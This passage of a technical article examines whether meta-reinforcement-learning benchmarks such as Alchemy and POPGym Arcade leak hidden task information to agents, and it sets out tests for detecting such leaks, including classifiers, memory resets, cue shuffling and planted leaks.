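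They compared these players with two deep RL agents that have memory, IMPALA and V-MPO. They also trained V-MPO on a symbolic version of the game, which replaces the images with a list of stone and potion features and lets the agent choose a stone and a container directly.

| Player | Access to the chemistry | Average score per trial |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D | Must infer it | 140.2 |
| Random heuristic | Doesn't use it | 145.7 |
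| V-MPO, symbolic | Must infer it | 155.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D | Must infer it | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | Infers it exactly | 284.4 |
| Oracle | Knows it from the start | 288.5 |

Each score is an average over 1,000 trials, with a standard error of about 1.5. The oracle beats the heuristic by about 143 points, and the ideal observer gains 139 of those points by inference. V-MPO beats the heuristic by only about 10. That gain is too large to be chance, but it isn't good evidence of inference, because a memoryless player could probably improve on random dipping too.

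Wang and colleagues then trained V-MPO with the full chemistry as an extra input. In the symbolic version, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's. They also gave it the ideal observer's belief, which is the set of chemistries still possible. Its score was then somewhat lower but still far above 155. In the 3D version, both inputs helped less. Adding the symbolic observations to the 3D images brought the scores close to the ideal observer's again, so the main difficulty was probably connecting the chemistry to what was on the screen.

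### What a low score shows about leaks

The symbolic result is good evidence that the ordinary observations contain no easy leak. V-MPO could use the chemistry when it was in the input, so if the ordinary observations had revealed it as plainly, V-MPO should have learned to use it there too and scored far above 155. It trained on at least 100 million symbolic trials, so each chemistry came up hundreds of times on average. Even memorizing which cue went with which chemistry would have helped it in the test.

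But this doesn't rule out a leak, because V-MPO also failed to use information it had gathered. Its random dipping revealed most of the chemistry, yet it used as many potions in the tenth episode as in the first, so it could have failed to use a leak as well. In 3D, V-MPO couldn't make full use of the chemistry even when given it directly, so it could easily have missed a subtle visual cue.

Alver and Precup attribute the near-random scores to Alchemy's complexity, which they think prevents the agent from forming an accurate belief. Two later results suggest this is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained V-MPO to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the symbolic version, its score then approached the ideal observer's without privileged input at test time.

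In the other result, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022, *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*) trained a transformer on a million trials of random play to predict the next observation and reward, and planned with those predictions using a search algorithm. Their agent clearly beat the original V-MPO on symbolic Alchemy without being given the chemistry. The original agents' low scores therefore reflected their own limitations as well as the game's difficulty, so those scores are weaker evidence about leaks.

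In Alchemy, the no-leak ceiling is little help in judging whether a high-scoring agent used a leak. The ideal observer comes close to that ceiling, and the oracle scores only 4.1 points more than the ideal observer, with a standard error of about 2.2 on the difference. Even a complete leak would therefore hardly raise the score of an agent that already infers perfectly.

The number of potions used is more informative. The ideal observer uses fewer potions in the last episode than in the first because it no longer needs to experiment. V-MPO also used fewer potions by the last episode when it received the belief as input. When it received the chemistry itself, it was efficient from the start and its potion use didn't fall, and a leak of the whole chemistry should produce the same pattern. The agent with the additional prediction task used fewer potions as the trial went on, so its high score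 probably came from inference.

### Later uses of Alchemy

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) built a text version of Alchemy to test language models, including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Some models beat the memoryless heuristic. Sawyer and colleagues say the original RL agents could not, which is a slight overstatement because V-MPO beat it by ten points. The language models struggled to improve from one episode to the next, but some improved when prompted to summarize their observations at regular intervals.

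They also changed the chemistry partway through without telling the models. Some of the models that wrote summaries recovered by learning the new rules. Such a change is a useful check for leaks because an agent that reads the chemistry from a cue in the observation should adjust as soon as the cue changes, while one that infers it should do worse until it has gathered new evidence.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still uses the symbolic version of Alchemy. It compares a learned model of the game with exact Bayesian inference, which rules out every candidate set of rules that conflicts with an observed transition. Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether Alchemy's original observations leak the chemistry.

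### Games with a visible and a hidden version

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) introduced POPGym Arcade, a set of ten simple video games, in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. Each game has a visible version, in which the current image shows everything the agent needs, and a hidden version, in which the image leaves something out. The two versions share the same rules and image format. With three difficulty levels and two image sizes, this makes 120 environments, all of which use the same five actions.

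In Navigator, for example, the agent has to reach a treasure without touching explosives, and the hidden version shows their positions only in the first image. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The hidden version removes the cart and pole after the first image and leaves only arrows that show how fast they are moving.

The information that POPGym Arcade hides usually isn't a task parameter. In BattleShip, the agent fires at squares to find ships, and neither version shows where the ships are. The visible version shows all past hits and misses, while the hidden version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. Comparing the two versions therefore measures how much having to remember past results lowers the agent's performance. The Alchemy experiment instead measured how much the agent gains from knowing the task.

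Wang, He and colleagues offer four tools for studying memory. Two of them compare average returns, written here as J, for agents with and without memory:

$$\text{Observability Gap} = J_{\text{memory}}^{\text{visible}} - J_{\text{memory}}^{\text{hidden}}, \qquad \text{Memory Bias} = J_{\text{memory}}^{\text{visible}} - J_{\text{no memory}}^{\text{visible}}.$$

The Observability Gap is how much return the memory agent loses when the information is hidden. The Memory Bias is the effect of giving an agent memory in a game that doesn't require it, including side effects such as a larger network or harder training.

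The other two tools measure how much past images affect the agent's current decision. One draws saliency maps, like those in the Sonic experiments, but of earlier images. The other, Recall Density, calculates each image's share of the total effect and averages it over many episodes. For the image at time t, that share is

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_i \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(a) \rVert_1},$$

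where Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the value of action a at the end of the recorded sequence, and the gradient measures how sensitive that estimate is to the image.

### Why returns alone are misleading

Wang, He and colleagues compared seven memory models with a memoryless network, using five training runs each. Two of the memory models, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average return in the hidden versions, 0.469 and 0.471. But GDN's Observability Gap was 0.090 smaller, and its Memory Bias was 0.091 more negative. The definitions imply that

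$$J_{\text{memory}}^{\text{hidden}} = J_{\text{no memory}}^{\text{visible}} + \text{Memory Bias} - \text{Observability Gap},$$

so the two differences almost cancel. GDN was better at making up for the missing information, but adding it to the agent did more harm in other ways.

The Memory Bias, averaged over all games, was negative for every memory model. On BattleShip and MineSweeper, adding memory layers beyond a certain point made the bias worse, while a larger memory state tended to reduce the gap.

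The averages hide large differences between games. The table compares the memoryless network with the LRU, the memory model with the best overall return. The last column shows how much more return the memoryless network lost than the LRU when the information was hidden, a rough estimate of how much remembering contributed.

| Game and level | No memory, visible → hidden | LRU, visible → hidden | Contribution of remembering |
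|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, easy | 0.99 → 0.86 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.13 |
| CartPole, hard | 0.95 → 0.31 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.62 |
| NoisyPole, hard | 0.70 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.04 |
| BattleShip, hard | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Navigator, easy | 0.88 → −0.20 | 0.91 → 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Tetris, easy | −0.23 → −0.23 | −0.99 → −0.99 | 0.00 |

NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with random disturbances, shows how a memory agent can lead for reasons other than remembering. The LRU leads by 0.31 in the hidden version, but also by 0.27 in the visible one. Its larger network may help, or it may combine several images to measure movements that are hard to see in one. If the hidden version leaked everything, the LRU would presumably still lead by about 0.27, and someone who compared only the hidden-version scores would conclude that the game requires memory and has no leak.

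The LRU scores 0.97 in both versions of NoisyPole, but this tie is weak evidence that its memory recovered everything that was hidden, because a leak would produce the same result. The memoryless network loses only 0.04 in NoisyPole. In CartPole, it drops to 0.31 on the hard level, which shows that the hidden information matters there and that the current image doesn't reveal it.

That small loss is surprising, because Wang, He and colleagues added the noise to make memory more necessary. They note that some memoryless policies can do well in the hidden version of CartPole, and expected noise to prevent this. On the medium and hard levels, however, the memoryless network did much better in hidden NoisyPole (0.74 and 0.66) than in hidden CartPole (0.47 and 0.31). An unintended cue may explain this, but the noise may also have changed how precisely the agent needs to control the pole.

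If a memory agent and a memoryless one score about the same, that doesn't establish a leak either. On the easy level of hidden CartPole, MinGRU scores 0.87 and the memoryless network 0.86, but the LRU, which also has memory, scores 0.99. Memory can therefore help there, and the near-tie mostly reflects MinGRU's weakness. Five human players, who could presumably remember what they had seen, also scored about the same as the memoryless network over all the hidden versions.

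The estimate in the last column assumes that adding memory has the same side effects in both versions, but the LRU did better in BattleShip when information was hidden. Showing more information can't lower the best possible score, so the difference must come from training. A contribution near zero could also mean that an agent never learned to use the information.

### Memory that affects decisions without being needed

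In the visible versions, the current image is enough, so earlier images should have no effect on the agent's value estimates. Recall Density shows that images from the first two-thirds of an episode had a substantial effect in every game, even though the networks had a direct connection that bypassed the memory. Wang, He and colleagues call this value smearing. They suggest it is one cause of the negative Memory Bias, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

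Smearing can also make agents fragile. In POPGym Arcade, adding noise to a single CartPole image could still change the agent's action 50 or 100 steps later. So an agent's decisions can depend on its history even if it hasn't inferred anything from that history. Erasing the agent's memory could also lower its score merely by putting the network in an unfamiliar state, even if it was getting the answer from a leak.

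POPGym Arcade's paper appeared at a conference in 2026, and nobody seems to have published an independent audit of the benchmark yet. The Tetris results are worth checking. The hidden version makes blocks invisible once they land, and human players did worse on it at every level. But the memoryless network's average return and standard deviation are the same to two decimal places in the hidden and visible versions on all three levels. The network may have ignored the landed blocks, someone may have copied the same results into both columns, or the setting that hides the blocks may not have worked in those runs.

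## Tests that reveal a leak, and what each can miss

A researcher who suspects a leak can run several kinds of test, since comparing more scores won't explain the identical Tetris results in POPGym Arcade. The two-door game is simple enough that we can calculate each test's result.

A trial lasts five episodes, and in 90% of trials the wall's tint matches the correct door. Three agents play this game. One has no memory and follows the tint, another ignores the tint and infers the door from its rewards, and a third uses both the tint and its rewards. A fourth agent, also without memory, plays a variant in which the wall is grey in the first episode and its tint always matches the correct door afterwards.

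| Test | Follows the tint | Infers the door | Does both | Follows the late tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal score) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Reset memory before every episode | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Classify the first observation (chance: 50%) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Train a new agent on the wall alone | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shuffle the tint between trials | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
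| Always show the wrong tint | 0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Compare first and last episodes | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.9 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Compare with the no-leak ceiling of 4.5 | Not above | Not above | Above | Not above |

The classifier and the wall-only agent test the game itself, so their results are high even in the column for the agent that ignores the wall. Without the tint, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50% and the wall-only agent's score to 2.5. Shuffling the tint and showing the wrong tint are the only tests that lower the score of every agent that uses the tint without changing the inferring agent's score. But a researcher has to suspect that the wall leaks information before running either of them.

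### Predicting the task before the agent acts

The easiest test doesn't require an agent. The researcher resets the environment in many tasks, saves each first observation with the hidden parameter, trains a classifier on some tasks and tests it on the rest. If the classifier beats chance, the first observation carries information about the parameter, and the researcher then has to determine whether the designer meant to display it. Chance here is the accuracy of the best constant guess, so if the left door were correct in 70% of trials, chance would be 70%. With two equally likely doors and 20 held-out trials, guessing gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a cue as strong as the tint is easy to detect.

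Testing on held-out tasks misses leaks that occur only in training tasks, such as the random wall patterns. To find those, the test should check whether the classifier can identify each training task from fresh resets of that task. In ML1, the classifier would succeed almost every time if the object returns to the same place at every reset, as the documentation suggests.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, used such classifiers to find accidental leaks. In one of their imitation-learning tasks, a simulated robot arm lifts an object to feel its weight, puts it down, waits, and then must grasp it from a side that depends on the weight. A classifier identified the weight class from observations made during the wait with 88.5% accuracy, against 25% by chance. The loaded arm had put the object down 1 to 11 millimetres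 too far forward and slightly turned, so the object's position revealed its weight. After they added a fixture that put the object back in place, accuracy fell to about 25%.

Other recordings contained two more leaks. Tiny contact effects revealed the object's weight with 79–93% accuracy until the researchers added sensor noise and attached the object without contact. In a set of camera images, each picture was one step late, so the picture paired with a placing decision already showed its result.

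A classifier given only the first observation would have missed all three. Li, Xu and colleagues instead tested several phases of an episode, which would also catch the late tint. Testing later phases requires more care, because later observations contain legitimate evidence about the task, and the movements of an expert that knows the task can reveal it, as they do in logged data. Using the same random actions in every task solves only the second problem.

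### Removing memory

A researcher can test whether an agent needs its memory by wiping that memory before every episode and withholding the previous action and reward. In the two-door game, the agent that infers the task then scores 2.5 instead of 4.5, while the agent that follows the tint still scores 4.5.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an agent trained to adapt to new tasks within a few attempts, and stresses that the memory should reset only when the task changes. An agent trained this way starts every trial with a blank memory but never has one in the middle of an episode. Wiping its memory between episodes is therefore less likely to disrupt its behavior than wiping it at an arbitrary step.

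A single wipe late in a trial may also understate how much an agent depends on its memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents on mazes and Procgen games. After adapting to a task, the agents settled into a repeating cycle of internal activity and quickly returned to it when their memory was disturbed. A complete wipe may be a larger disturbance than the ones the researchers tried, but an agent that depends on its memory might still recover fast enough that its total score hardly changes. It therefore helps to look at the steps immediately after the wipe.

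A score that stays high after the wipe doesn't prove a leak. In the HalfCheetah velocity task, for example, forgetting the target barely lowers the score, because the agent can soon find it again. The agent may also have stored the information somewhere else. *RMBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks that need memory, reports that the benefit of a memory component depends on whether another part of the agent already has the same information. One of Li, Xu and colleagues' policies stored an object's destination in the position of its own gripper, which differed by about 2 centimetres between the two destinations. Wiping the network's memory would have left that record in place, so the researcher should reset the environment at the same time.

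Another version of this test trains a memoryless agent from scratch. The agent can score better than random play without a leak, because its observations may include useful information that the designer meant to show. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent chose between options whose values depended on a hidden causal structure, and the input showed which option an outside intervention had set to −5. A memoryless agent learned to avoid that option and otherwise chose more or less at random. It averaged 0.08, compared with −1.25 for a random agent.

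The two agents should differ only in memory. *Remember what you did?* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, compares its memory agent with a memoryless one that shares the same component for choosing actions. Even this control is imperfect, because memory can change an agent's score in a game that doesn't require it, as the Memory Bias measurements in POPGym Arcade showed. A poorly built memory agent can also create a false alarm, because it may only tie with the memoryless one, as it would if the task had leaked. Ni and colleagues found that giving a recurrent agent extra inputs such as past rewards could raise its return by up to 30%, and that almost no two earlier papers had built such agents in the same way.

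Gradually shortening the agent's history gives more detail. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) did this with a transformer agent on problems including a three-armed slot machine. The agent's reward fell sharply as the history got shorter, and below a certain length it stopped exploring. If a leak had made history unnecessary, the reward would have stayed nearly the same.

### Isolating, masking and swapping a channel

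A researcher who suspects a particular channel, such as the wall's colour, can train an agent on that channel alone to see how much reward the agent can earn from it. Song and colleagues did this with the Sonic scoreboard. The agent should not receive rewards as input, because it could infer the task from them.

Natural language inference has a longer history of such tests. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If a model that sees only the hypothesis does well, the dataset contains unintended cues. But *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a dataset can still contain such cues when the hypothesis-only model fails. Adding one word of the premise solved 15% of the examples on which hypothesis-only models had failed.

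The same can happen with two doors. Suppose the left door is correct whenever the wall and the floor have the same colour, and each wall colour and each floor colour is equally common whichever door is correct. An agent trained on only the wall or only the floor would score 2.5, while an agent that saw both could score 5.

A classifier's success is also easy to misread, because the agent may not use a cue that the classifier can decode. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited examples so that a model given only part of the input would fail. Models given the full input still solved most of them, so they must have used the rest of the input despite the cues. Similarly, one agent in the table ignores the wall, even though a classifier can decode a cue from it.

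A researcher has to change a cue to find out whether a trained agent uses it. Masking the cue is simple but can lower the score for other reasons. Hiding the object's position in Meta-World would remove a possible guide to the goal, but the robot also needs that position to pick up the object. If an agent has never seen a grey wall, painting the wall grey might confuse it even if it had ignored the wall's tint. Changing an irrelevant part of the image by the same amount is a useful control.

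Shuffling avoids some of these problems because the agent has seen every tint before, although some combinations of tint and room may be new. If a channel also carries information the agent needs, the researcher should leave it visible and break only its link with the hidden parameter. In ML1, that means moving the object while keeping the goal fixed. Retraining the agent with the cue masked or shuffled removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the result applies to a different agent.

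Masking can miss a leak if the same information is available elsewhere. For instance, the Humanoid's inertia entries would still reveal its mass if someone deleted the masses. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), a study of how language-model agents recover from errors, had a similar problem. One of its baselines did about as well as the new method because the error messages contained the fix. Correcting the messages didn't have the expected effect, and the researchers then found that the task prompts contained the answers too.

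The remaining test pairs one task's cue with another task's rewards or dynamics, as Yuan and Lu did when they swapped recordings in offline meta-RL. In the two-door game, this means always showing the wrong tint. This has a larger effect than shuffling because the tint follower now earns 0 in every trial. The inferring agent still never earns less than 4. The agent that does both opens the wrong door once, then corrects itself and averages 4.0. A drop to 4.0 doesn't mean the agent can't adapt, since an ideal Bayesian agent would lose the same amount because following a 90% reliable cue is the best first move. Looking at individual episodes shows whether an agent recovers or keeps making the same mistake.

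### Curves, first actions and ceilings

Episode-by-episode scores are often available without new experiments. A high score in the first episode that doesn't improve later is a warning sign of a leak, but it is normal in many locomotion tasks. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) found that its agent did about as well in the first episode as in the last on three such tasks, because it could infer the task from the reward at any step. Agents can also succeed early by using what they learned in training. In the paper's grid world, they spent most of the first episode searching squares that had contained goals in training, so they would find a goal in one of those squares sooner than by chance.

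The late tint produces the opposite error. An agent that follows it scores 0.5 in the first episode and 1 in the others, the same as an agent that infers the door. Alver and Precup's slot-machine experiment had the same ambiguity. Resetting memory tells the two agents apart, because only the inferring agent's score falls.

A more specific check uses the agent's first action a₀. The agent chooses it using only the first observation o₀ and perhaps some randomness, so

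$$I(w;a_0) \le I(w;o_0).$$

If the first observation carries no information about the task w, the first action can't either. A researcher can therefore look for a leak without changing the environment, by recording first actions over many trials and comparing them between tasks. The tint follower opens the left door in 90% of trials where it is correct and in 10% of the others, whereas the inferring agent opens it equally often in both. A clear difference shows that the first observation reveals the task and that the agent uses that information. The test can miss a leak when the best first move, such as accelerating, is the same in every task. Comparing all actions up to the first informative reward or movement would catch more leaks in that case.

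In simple problems, the researcher can also calculate the no-leak ceiling. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* uses the score of an optimal belief-based policy as the ceiling for Battleship. It also gives an exact optimum for the T-maze, where an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and must remember which way to turn at the end. In the two-door game, only the agent that does both exceeds the ceiling, so this check would miss both agents that just follow a tint.

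Using another trained agent as the ceiling is riskier. In the same paper, recurrent agents that saw only the positions of the Ant and Walker bodies beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. The difference must come from training, as it did for the LRU in POPGym Arcade. The paper recommends using the same general settings for every agent, such as network width and the number of parallel environments, because both can change the results considerably.

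### Planting a leak to check the tests

Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of meta-RL benchmarks for leaks. In the closest recent work, Li, Xu and colleagues planted a leak of known size in one of their robot tasks, in which an arm has to remember which of two slots an object belongs in. While the arm waited, holding the object, they shifted the object's reported height up or down depending on the correct slot. They trained 16 policies for each size of shift and counted a policy as correct if it made the right placing decision in more than 95% of held-out examples.

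| Shift (mm) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Correct policies, out of 16 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Correct policies whose memory failed to retain the slot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

The reported height already had 2 millimetres of noise. Shifts smaller than that had no clear effect on success, but larger ones made the agents look much better. Before the experiment, Li, Xu and colleagues had decided to flag correct policies that stored less than 0.9 bits in memory, since remembering one of two slots takes one bit. This rule flagged only one of the 96 policies, because the others had filled their memory with other information.

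The last row of the table comes from a rule they devised after seeing the results, which checks memory for the slot itself. It raised no false alarms among 166 correct runs of ordinary learners without the planted leak. But it missed most of the policies with the largest leak, probably because their memory held a copy of the slot taken from the reported height. So finding the task in an agent's memory doesn't show that the agent inferred it. The clusters that Najar and colleagues found in METTA's representations have the same problem. A classifier applied directly to the observations avoids it.

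Planting a leak would be useful in meta-RL too. If tests can't detect a cue that the researcher added on purpose, a clean result from them is weak evidence that the benchmark has no leak.

### Which tests to run first

A sensible order starts with whatever needs no training:

1. List everything that differs between tasks, and print the first observation from several of them. This would reveal an unmasked goal or a block of body masses within minutes.
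2. Train classifiers on first observations, once to predict the hidden parameter in held-out tasks and once to identify the training tasks.
3. Plot an existing agent's results by episode and by step, and compare its first actions between tasks.
4. Run the same agent with its memory reset, then with the suspected cue shuffled, and then with the wrong cue.
5. Train new agents, one without memory and one on the suspected channel alone. If the cue matters, also retrain the original agent without it.

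The ceiling can be calculated at any point in this order if the problem is simple enough, but for most benchmarks the calculation is infeasible. The memory reset is worth running even if the classifiers find nothing, because they use only the first observation. If the classifiers do find a leak, the shuffle shows whether the agent relies on it.

The first two steps could also run automatically whenever someone changes the benchmark. *Self-Reflective APIs* provides its check for leaked answers as a script for this purpose. Meta-World's history of undocumented changes suggests that a benchmark without a leak today may have one after an update.

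### Designing leaks out

The most useful precaution is to draw a task's appearance and its hidden parameter independently. This removes persistent leaks through appearance, but an agent can still memorize a fixed appearance for each training task. The designer should therefore redraw the appearance at every episode.

Starting states need the same treatment. If the environment draws a new one at each reset from the same distribution in every task, then p₀(x₀ | w) = p₀(x₀), and the starting state doesn't change the agent's belief about the task. If the task limits the possible starting states, the first classifier shows how much they still reveal about it.

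Episode length can also leak information about the task. If larger mazes have longer time limits and the agent sees the time remaining, it can infer something about the maze's size before it moves. Using the same time limit for every maze prevents this, as does drawing the limit at random, independently of the task. Ending an episode early when the agent succeeds isn't a leak in itself, because the agent got that information by acting.

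Adding random noise to observations doesn't reliably hide a cue. If the cue shifts a sensor reading by the same amount at every step, an agent with memory can average out much of the noise. Averaging 16 readings reduces independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres to 0.5 millimetres. A random offset that stays the same for the whole episode is harder to remove, because averaging within the episode doesn't reduce it.

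Masks should cover every step. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* does this in its version of ML45 by setting the goal coordinates to zero throughout, so the agent has to infer both the task family and the goal. It also adds a test in which the objects stay on the table but the robot has to move its gripper to a hidden target, so the agent can no longer work out what to do by recognizing a drawer. When the target is neither very close nor out of range, the reward is 10 × (1 − d/1.2), where d is the distance to the target. The agent can calculate d from each such reward, and four readings from positions that don't lie in one plane are enough to locate the target. An agent could therefore succeed in its first episode on this test without any leak.
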